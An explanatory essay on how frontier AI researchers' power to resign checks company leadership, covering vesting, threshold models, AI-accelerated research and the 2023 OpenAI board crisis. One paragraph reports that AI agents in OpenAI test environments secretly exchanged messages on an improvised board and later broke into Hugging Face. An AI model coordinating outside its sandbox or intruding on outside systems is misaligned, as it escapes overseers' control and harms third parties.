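# Employee exit as a check on the governance of frontier AI companies

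## What does it mean for staff departures to check an AI company's leaders?

Employee exit means leaving an organisation or credibly threatening to leave it. It matters in AI governance because frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on a small number of researchers whom competitors would gladly hire. If enough of these researchers would leave over a decision, the lab's chief executive and other senior executives have a reason not to make it. The standard example is from November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

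### Who can formally restrain the leadership

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both set up so that outside investors do not choose most of the board.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission, which for OpenAI is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, although it held only 26% of the equity when this arrangement began in October 2025. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also hold back a new model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026),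 a group critical of the restructuring. The group welcomed this but doubted that the oversight is thorough. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the business, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee it.

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, relies on a trust whose workings Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, holds a special share that elects a majority of the board. Through a joint company, the seven co-founders own another share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a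 vote. Amazon and Google, two of its large partners, hold stock with no votes except where the law requires them. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a co-founder, the leadership shares control of the votes that would restrain it. Investors in this position can apply pressure only by ceasing to supply money.

Public authorities have some power too. Before letting OpenAI restructure, Delaware's attorney general demanded, among other things, that the nonprofit keep the sole power to appoint the business's directors (Delaware News, 2025). California's SB 53 exposes developers to penalties for breaking their own safety frameworks. But developers write those frameworks themselves, and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI published a narrower one in May 2026 to meet the law while its older, stricter commitments stayed outside it.

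Employees might add to other checks on a company's leaders because they see problems early. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Agents from the same evaluations later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role only on 21 July. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard anything in between. Seeing the problem early was not enough, because the team did not understand at the time what it had found.

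They are also hard to replace. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were then earning $5 million a year or more. By October 2026, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. This is one investor's opinion, but it is an unusually direct version of the case for exit as a check.

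### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) two ways customers or members can respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys another brand or a member resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by complaining, petitioning or voting. Managers notice exit as a fall in sales or membership, from which they can tell that something is wrong but seldom what it is. They can learn what is wrong from voice, if they listen.

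Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they would otherwise have left. It delays exit and so gives voice time to work. It can also give a threat to leave more weight, because managers know that loyal members do not make such threats lightly. Hirschman also worried that easy exit weakens voice by drawing away the people best able to speak up.

Hirschman's scheme needs some adjusting before it fits a research laboratory. Looking back on the book, he recalled having assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice unless loyalty is present, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. That fits a customer changing brands of toothpaste, but a researcher who leaves a frontier lab may give up close colleagues, access to enormous computing resources and a large amount of unpaid equity. The lab also loses the researcher's labour and knowledge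 of what goes on inside, rather than the revenue a company loses when a customer leaves.

Staff can also combine exit and voice. An open letter from staff who intend to stay is voice alone. A letter in which they promise to resign unless the company changes course is voice backed by a threat of exit. Resigning and publicly explaining why is both exit and voice.

### Four ways in which leaving can act

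When someone resigns, the company loses their work, and the harm depends on how long it takes to find someone as good. *Researchers United?* contrasts AI labs with companies such as Airbnb and Snap, where thousands of people could perform most roles. Employees can exert this pressure without organising or giving a reason, but if they give no reason, the leadership may draw the wrong lesson or none. The Brookings commentary describes limits on this pressure. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the leadership controls those budgets. When someone resigns in frustration, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

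When employees threaten to leave together, the company faces a loss it might not survive, even if it could tolerate each departure separately. The threat also comes with a demand, so the leaders know how to end it. Such threats are hard to coordinate because a researcher who signs alone risks their career and achieves nothing. The risk is small if nearly everyone signs, so each person's willingness depends on what they expect the others to do. Carrying out the threat is usually bad for both sides, so it influences leaders, if at all, before anyone has left.

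Departures can also influence people outside the company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in public posts that Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon said the reason for leaving was seeing at first hand how fast the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Outsiders cannot inspect a lab themselves, and a warning from someone who has just given up a coveted job is harder to dismiss as talk. Other researchers had left with similar warnings, but Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) points out that this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Such a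 warning puts pressure on the leadership only indirectly, when legislators, customers, investors or possible recruits react to it.

Finally, people who leave can found a competitor. Employees in Silicon Valley have done this since 1957, when eight of them left Shockley Semiconductor and set up Fairchild Semiconductor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and, later, Safe Superintelligence, and some founders of such companies have said they left to build AI with different values on safety. *Researchers United?* argues that the new companies show that other approaches are viable and put pressure on the company their founders left. They also compete for the same researchers and investors. But a new lab adds another competitor to the race, and its founders' intentions do not determine how it will behave once it is competing. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and a rival founded by its former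 staff, concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

### How frontier labs pay researchers

Whether employees can afford to leave depends a good deal on how the company pays them. Researchers receive a cash salary and equity, a stake in the company. This may be shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later.

Employees come to own this equity in instalments, on a schedule called vesting. Suppose a lab grants a researcher equity worth $4 million that vests in equal monthly parts over four years. After eighteen months the researcher owns 18/48 of it, or $1.5 million, and would forfeit the other $2.5 million by resigning. If the company's value has tripled since the grant, the forfeited part is worth $7.5 million. A rise in the company's value therefore increases what an employee loses by leaving, at least until the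 equity vests. Terms vary, and Curi counts favourable vesting schedules among the perks top researchers now obtain.

Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash. The shares don't trade on an exchange as a listed company's do, so an employee who wants to sell has to find a buyer who will accept limited information about the business, and often needs the company's permission as well. An employee can hold shares worth several million dollars on paper and still lack the cash to buy a house.

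Private companies deal with this by arranging tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes one that Anthropic was preparing in February for some employees, alongside a funding round that could bring in more than $20 billion. Employees ended up selling less than the $6 billion of shares that investors wanted, because they were holding on for the stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*.

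A listing lets staff sell much more of their stock than a tender offer does. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, current and former employees, together with consultants, officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion, more than four times what investors had sought in the tender offer. Lock-up agreements, under which holders promise not to sell for a time after a listing, cover most of the remaining shares and expire in stages over the following year.

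In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, Palazzolo expected it to make many of the company's employees millionaires, if not billionaires, and asked what would follow. The answer is not obvious, because a listing lets employees sell their vested equity, which makes them less dependent on their next pay cheque, but doesn't speed up the vesting of the rest. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

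### When departures count as a check

Staff departures check an AI company's leaders only if the prospect of them changes the leaders' decisions. Even a long run of resignations is not a check if the leaders replace the people who leave and make the same decisions anyway. A threat to resign may be a strong check even if nobody carries it out. The same may be true when nobody makes a threat but executives expect resignations and change their plans to avoid them, though such cases leave little evidence and are easy to undercount.

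Applying the test means asking what else could explain a company's decision. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The sequence suggests staff influence, but Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to a growing political backlash and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents, either of which might have been enough. Open criticism is also voice rather than exit, so before crediting exit one would want some sign that the leadership feared losing people.

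The test does not measure whether the changed decision was a good one. Staff can use the power to leave to demand a slower release schedule, but also a faster one, higher pay or the return of a chief executive they like. The Brookings commentary expects researchers to push towards caution, since they have less ego at stake than executives and less incentive to maximise the value of the stock regardless of the consequences. This may be true of many of them, but researchers own stock too. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together held 47% of OpenAI's business after the 2025 restructuring, and an employee with unvested equity gains when the company grows quickly.

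## When does a threat to leave have force?

The force of a threat to resign depends on whether the employee would rather leave than stay and whether the leadership would rather concede than lose people.

### The employee's decision

An employee gains by leaving when

O + M > S + F

Here O is the value of the outside option, the employee's best alternative job or venture. M is a make-whole grant, which a new employer pays to replace what the employee gives up by leaving. S is the value of staying, including future pay, the work, the colleagues and how the employee feels about the way the company is run. F is the pay the employee would forfeit by leaving, mostly unvested equity.

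Suppose a researcher values an outside job at $6 million and would receive a $2 million make-whole grant for taking it. The researcher values the current job at $5 million, and resigning would forfeit another $4 million. Leaving is worth $8 million in total and staying is worth $9 million, so the researcher stays. The leadership then decides to release a model that the researcher considers unsafe. If the researcher would give up $2 million to avoid working for a company that did this, the total for staying falls to $7 million, and the researcher leaves.

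Only employees whose choice depends on the decision put any pressure on the leadership. If S₁ is the value of staying when the leadership refuses a demand and S₂ is the value when it concedes, these are the employees for whom

S₁ + F < O + M < S₂ + F

In the example, a threat to leave has force only if the person's outside offer totals between $7 million and $9 million. Someone with a $6 million offer will stay whatever the leadership decides, so their threat is a bluff. The leadership also gains nothing by conceding to someone with a $10 million offer, who will leave anyway. A better job market therefore adds to the pressure only until offers pass the top of the range. The range is wider for people who care more about the decision.

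### The leadership's decision

The leadership concedes when the expected loss from departures exceeds the cost of conceding, so a small chance of a mass departure can matter more than the certainty of a few resignations. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a lab $500 million. If ten researchers are certain to resign unless the lab delays, and each resignation costs $20 million in lost work and recruitment, the loss is $200 million and the leadership releases the model. But if there is a 10% chance that most of the staff will leave and the company will lose $20 billion in value as a result, the expected loss is $2 billion and the leadership should delay.

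The force of a threat to leave depends on how much the people making the decision would lose. A chief executive with a large shareholding loses money when the company's value collapses, but the directors of a nonprofit might accept the collapse if they believe it serves the mission. Leaders also have a reason to refuse apart from the decision itself, because conceding teaches employees that threats work. And they may lose less by paying retention grants to the few people they most need to keep.

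These calculations imply four conditions for a threat to leave to have force. The staff must be hard to replace, or losing them would do the company little harm. They need a real outside option, or the leadership will not believe they would leave. They must be able to coordinate, unless losing just one of them would be ruinous. They also have to know what the leadership is doing.

Employees can threaten to leave over a decision only if they know about it. In April 2026, Meta installed software on its employees' computers to record keystrokes, mouse movements and screen activity as training data for AI. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and that Meta had scaled it back by June. The petition was voice rather than exit, and a threat to resign might not have worried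 Meta much, since it was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time. But everyone affected could see what the company was doing. If a frontier lab cuts a safety test short, perhaps a dozen people know, and those who would have resigned over it may not be among them.

### Why a petition can stall when most people agree with it

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers a way to work out when a group will act together. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Strikes are one of its examples. Striking is risky when few others do it, so teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers who have it.

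Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, even though the crowd is almost identical.

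The same reasoning applies to a letter in which researchers promise to resign unless the leadership reverses a decision. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers with the thresholds in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives their thresholds after another company guarantees them all jobs, assuming this lowers each threshold by 15 signatures, or to zero if it was below 15.

| Researchers | Signatures they must see first | With a guaranteed job for everyone |
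|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 45 | 50 | 35 |
| 5 | Will never sign | Will never sign |

Without the offer, five people sign immediately and five more follow. The next group is waiting for 20 signatures, so the letter stalls at ten, even though 95 of the 100 researchers would sign it under the right conditions. With the offer, ten sign at once. That is enough for the next ten to sign, and 20 signatures are enough for the 30 after them. Once there are 50 signatures, the remaining 45 join, for a total of 95.

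In this example, the offer has made it less risky to sign early, though nobody has become angrier with the leadership. It must cover everyone to have this effect. An offer to one star researcher would let that person leave but would do little for a colleague who fears ending up unemployed. A general offer also lets a team move together, which makes the new job more attractive to people who value their colleagues. Microsoft made such an offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

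A small difference in the offer's effect can greatly change the number of signatures. If the offer lowered thresholds by nine signatures instead of 15, the letter would still stall at ten. If it lowered them by ten, the total would reach 95. Granovetter found a similar jump in a more realistic crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of thresholds increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

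A failed petition is therefore poor evidence that employees are content, and some who sign a successful one may not feel strongly. The outcome may surprise the company's leaders as much as anyone else. Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter describes a person who will join a crowd once half its members have joined, when 48 of 100 have done so. If 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of whom have joined, and the person gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Researchers who work in small teams presumably influence one another similarly.

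The model leaves out what the leadership does in the meantime. Executives can raise thresholds by hinting at dismissals, or reduce the number of potential signatories by settling with some of them. Organisers can respond by keeping names secret until enough people have signed. A union is a more permanent solution because a ballot means nobody has to go first. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Google DeepMind's London staff will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 employees. Its organisers want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, particularly work that would let militaries automate killing. Employees with that right could withhold their labour from a project without resigning.

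### How shareholders discipline managers by selling

Finance has a well-developed theory of exit as a check on managers. Shareholders who dislike how a company is run can sell their shares, which is known as the "Wall Street walk". *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) models a large shareholder with private information about the company. When this shareholder sells, other investors suspect bad news and the share price falls. Managers whose pay depends on the share price therefore have a reason to behave well beforehand, so the threat can work without a sale.

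In the model, a large shareholder's threat to leave often reduces the cost of conflicts between managers and shareholders. The threat is not necessarily more effective when the shareholder has more private information, and the results depend on whether managers are tempted to do something harmful or reluctant to do something useful.

The threat to leave can backfire by discouraging useful actions. Suppose managers begin a reform that is worthwhile but troublesome for them, and other investors raise the share price by $10 because such reforms usually add that much. A large shareholder who knows that this one will add only $2 sells while the price is high. The price then drops, and the managers get less credit than they would have if nobody had known better. Managers who expect this may not bother with modest reforms at all. Something similar could happen at a lab that sets up a safety team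 with little authority. If employees who know the team's limits resign in protest, outsiders may conclude that the whole company is reckless, and its leaders may decide that half-measures are not worth the trouble.

Resigning differs from selling shares in several ways. When a shareholder sells, someone else buys the shares and the company carries on as before, whereas a resignation deprives it of someone's work. A shareholder who sells on bad news avoids a loss, but a researcher who resigns usually forfeits money, which makes resignations rarer. A listed company's share price also falls within minutes of a large sale, but a private lab has no such price, and Anthropic has had one only since November 2026.

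A large shareholder can also move the share price alone, while most researchers would need colleagues to leave with them to have a similar effect. *The Wall Street Stampede*, by Cvijanovic, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, offers a closer parallel because it models several large shareholders at once. In the model, funds whose clients may withdraw money tend to sell when a better-informed investor sells, which strengthens the discipline on company managers. But a seller's other interests can weaken the threat. *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, by Dasgupta and Piacentino, showed that the threat loses credibility when fund managers are competing for investors' capital.

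Resignations can also be hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up Weng had co-founded, citing the role's toll on Weng's health. Days later, Weng was reported to be rejoining OpenAI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* recounts. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such departures reflect on the leadership, the work, the pay or none of these.

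### Scarce researchers and the people who control the computers

The Brookings commentary makes the plainest case that researchers are powerful because they are scarce. Labs need people with doctoral-level knowledge of a few subjects, and a doctorate takes years, so the supply cannot grow quickly when demand does. Open-source models and the popularity of the field have enlarged the pool since someone estimated it at 100 people, but few of the newcomers can extend what the best models do. The commentary describes the risk of losing staff as potentially fatal to a lab and reports that lab executives privately agree that their employees are powerful. This account of the executives' views is second-hand, but it is consistent with what labs pay.

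Even researchers whose skills are scarce cannot do much without computing power. A company's leadership decides which projects receive it, and can withhold it from a dissenter's work without dismissing anyone. The need for computing power also limits researchers' outside options, since a university post is not an equivalent job for someone who trains frontier models. According to Axios, top researchers care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built, as well as money. For many of them, a real outside option must therefore be another large lab or a start-up with very rich backers.

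The other limit is that a lab can replace the employees who leave. The Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model they thought too risky. It also mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers", who are less likely to object. If a lab replaces each critic who resigns with a believer, the next threat to leave will come from fewer people.

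A threat to leave has more force when people would leave together. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that science is a team effort rather than the work of lone geniuses. If so, a lab can survive losing a celebrated researcher more easily than that person's salary suggests. Losing a whole team would do more damage. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle those who remain.

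The wider technology industry shows how quickly this power can fade. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), the tech-worker organiser JS Tan says that while workers could easily find other jobs, employers gave them perks and discretion and often lived up to their progressive values. When interest rates rose around 2022, employers became less willing to spend heavily to keep people. Tan thinks they were also reacting to unrest among their own employees, and that they singled out diversity and AI ethics teams for layoffs partly to shift the balance of power. Tan has a side in this dispute, and two things changed at once, so the episode cannot show how much was due to the job market. But it fits the leadership's calculation above, in which staff lose influence when their departure would do the company less harm. It also suggests that leaders who have felt this pressure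 may look for ways to escape it.

### What happens when AI does more of the research

AI could make researchers easier to replace, and by late 2026 it was already doing much of their work. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration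 to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

AI speeds up research work more than it speeds up overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) cites an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that AI has made research work about ten times faster. In surveys, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve times.

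These figures measure how much faster people work with AI, so they don't show a tenfold fall in bargaining power. When employees threaten to leave, the leadership has to consider how well the lab would do without them. If a researcher with AI does the work of ten, the lab may lose the work of ten when that researcher resigns, until someone else can direct the same systems. Delays also matter more, because at double the former pace a lab loses as much progress in three months of disruption as it used to lose in six. Employees lose leverage when AI can choose the experiments, run them and judge the results without the person who resigned.

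OpenAI and Anthropic want AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reading experimental results and reviewing reports, according to *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026). *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a LessWrong essay, explains why a lab might then dismiss or sideline its researchers without any wish to seize power. People cost more than AI and may slow down a process that works better without them. The essay acknowledges that a company might keep them anyway, out of loyalty or concern about losing human oversight.

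Another LessWrong essay, *AI safety has 12 months left*, applies this to safety researchers. It argues that "We could leave" is a useful threat only if leaving creates a problem that the lab cannot solve by other means, and that safety researchers may remain scarce for just 12 to 18 months. One commenter objected that labs fund safety work mainly to please the star researchers who make models more capable. On that view, safety researchers never had much leverage of their own, and automating their work changes little while the stars remain scarce. Another commenter called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false". The disagreement is partly about whose departure would hurt the lab, since it might replace a safety researcher's work with AI and still fear losing a capabilities researcher who cares about safety.

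Automation can temporarily strengthen workers' position. Gans and Landry modelled a firm that needs its workers' cooperation to train the AI that will replace them. These workers have less to fear from dismissal, because their jobs will end anyway once the training succeeds. The firm therefore has to pay them more and may automate more slowly. The advantage disappears if the firm can credibly promise a large enough bonus for completing the training. Frontier labs are well placed to do that, since they already pay much of their compensation in equity.

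Leading researchers do not yet appear dispensable in the 2026 job market. Axios reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within about a month, and that OpenAI was reportedly bringing Weng back to work on AI that improves future AI. Yet some researchers told Axios that they saw a narrowing window in which their expertise would command a premium. If they are right, the people with the most leverage are building the systems that would remove it. As fewer people remain indispensable, they should find it easier to coordinate, but company leaders will find it cheaper to pay them all to stay.

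Automation may also weaken the check by leaving employees less aware of what is happening inside their company. Linch expects them to have less and less oversight as labs hand research over to AI. Some of the relevant facts are already disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An employee who had resolved to resign when that happened might not have known whether it had.

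## Why did OpenAI's board give way in November 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him the following Tuesday. In between, 747 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Their threat met most of the conditions for being effective because they were hard to replace, had guaranteed jobs elsewhere and acted together, but few of them knew why the board had dismissed Altman.

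Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath in October 2025. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026, and the jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The main witnesses all had an interest in how the events were portrayed. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, had since founded their own AI companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was answering Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission. Helen Toner, a former director, was explaining a decision that had led to her own departure from the board.

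### From the dismissal to the settlement

The board had six members at the time. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The others were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. On 16 November these four signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

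The directors announced the decision the next day on the company's website. They said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023) and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay on as an employee.

Altman testified at trial that he warned the directors a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it (Lopatto, 2026). According to the account of Toner's testimony in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), the directors had not consulted Microsoft, the other investors or any customers, and had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side of the story.

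Brockman resigned within hours, writing to colleagues, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three researchers were leaving the same day: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. All this happened before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job.

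On Saturday the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, while Nadella had lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff. The directors also seem to have discussed bringing Altman back. Altman later texted Murati to ask why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday and posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest pass. D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement that the other directors would accept, but Altman and Nadella told him it would not work, according to the texts Field describes. Murati wanted Altman back too and, according to the same texts, had even rehired him. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and said it stood by its decision. "Sam this is very bad," Murati wrote. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman,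 Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join.

Staff sent their letter to the board on Monday. Sutskever signed it and publicly said he regretted taking part in the dismissal. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to report within 30 days, and wrote that the board had handled the removal "very badly", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). The other three directors still did not resign. By the end of the day they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

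The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. The crisis was over by Wednesday, and the mass move to Microsoft never took place. OpenAI later promised an independent review of what had happened and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

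### What the staff demanded and threatened

The staff's letter demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman be reinstated. For the new directors, the staff suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The settlement gave them most of what they wanted, although D'Angelo stayed and Altman did not regain a seat on the board until March 2024.

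In their letter, the employees said much more about the board's conduct than about Altman's merits. They accused the directors of producing no evidence of wrongdoing and negotiating in bad faith, according to Fortune (2023). They complained that the directors had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They also wrote that executives had heard in a meeting with the board that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

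The wording of the threat was less firm than most accounts suggest. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. They added that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. They then wrote, in what reads like a promise, that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. Since "may" commits nobody to leaving, employees who only wanted to put pressure on the board could sign alongside those who were sure they would leave.

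More than 500 people, about 65% of the staff, had signed the letter by the time Fox Business obtained a copy. The count then passed 700, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By the end of Monday, 747 had signed, or 97% of the staff. The Associated Press, whose report the Inquirer carried, had a copy with signatures from a majority of the staff but could not independently confirm that they all came from employees.

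Sutskever's signature was the strangest, since he was demanding his own resignation as a director. Murati, whom the board had chosen three days earlier to run the company, signed first.

These numbers are good evidence that the staff were united in public, but weaker evidence of how many would have left. Signing became safer as the count rose, and by 700 signatures, holding out would have drawn more attention than signing. Employees also had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares. But some senior people had already resigned without any assurance of a job, which made the rest of the threat easier to believe.

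Senior executives were also involved in the letter. On Sunday night Altman, the dismissed chief executive, asked Murati, the interim one, whether it was time to send it to the board. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman in control of advanced AI. In a message to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, early on Monday, Murati called the letter "our petition". This does not mean that employees signed against their will, but Altman and Murati were discussing the timing of the threat before the board received it, and staff opposing their own executives would not have that kind of help.

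### How Microsoft's offer changed the board's choice

By Saturday, a day after the dismissal, Microsoft was preparing a company for OpenAI's staff to join. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified the legal work was complete within 24 hours, so Microsoft had somewhere to put the employees two days before they threatened to leave. Microsoft also offered to match the pay of anyone who followed Altman, according to Fortune (2024), though replacing their equity would have been a much larger undertaking.

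Nadella testified that the offer was meant to keep the group together. "I didn't want them to create a separate company", he said, and he didn't want recruiters to pick off employees (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He also claimed he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", because a mass departure would be very bad for both companies.

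The offer instead weakened the board's control. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and gave Altman much more leverage to demand reinstatement. She had a reason to blame the board's defeat on an outside company rather than on the board's own mistakes. But she was one of the three directors who held out after Sutskever changed sides, and her testimony is the most direct evidence of what persuaded any of them.

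Employees could have found work without Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join Inflection, another AI start-up. One investor told the Financial Times, in a report carried by the Irish Times, that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. These offers would have scattered people among several companies, while Microsoft's covered everyone and would have kept them together under Sam Altman, at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power.

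Murati worried that employees would scatter, so on Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the team, saying it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Musk had founded xAI that year. A threat to leave together works only if the group stays together until the other side concedes, and a competitor could have weakened this one by making twenty people a good offer.

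Microsoft's position also made the offer believable. It had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI and could have lost a great deal if the company collapsed, but hiring the staff would let it keep the people who made the technology. Its shares rose 2% to a record high on Monday, so investors did not seem to think hiring several hundred researchers would hurt it. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would back Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft.

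Toner also said that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held no equity in OpenAI, and at least one of them was ready to see it fail. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think these qualified.

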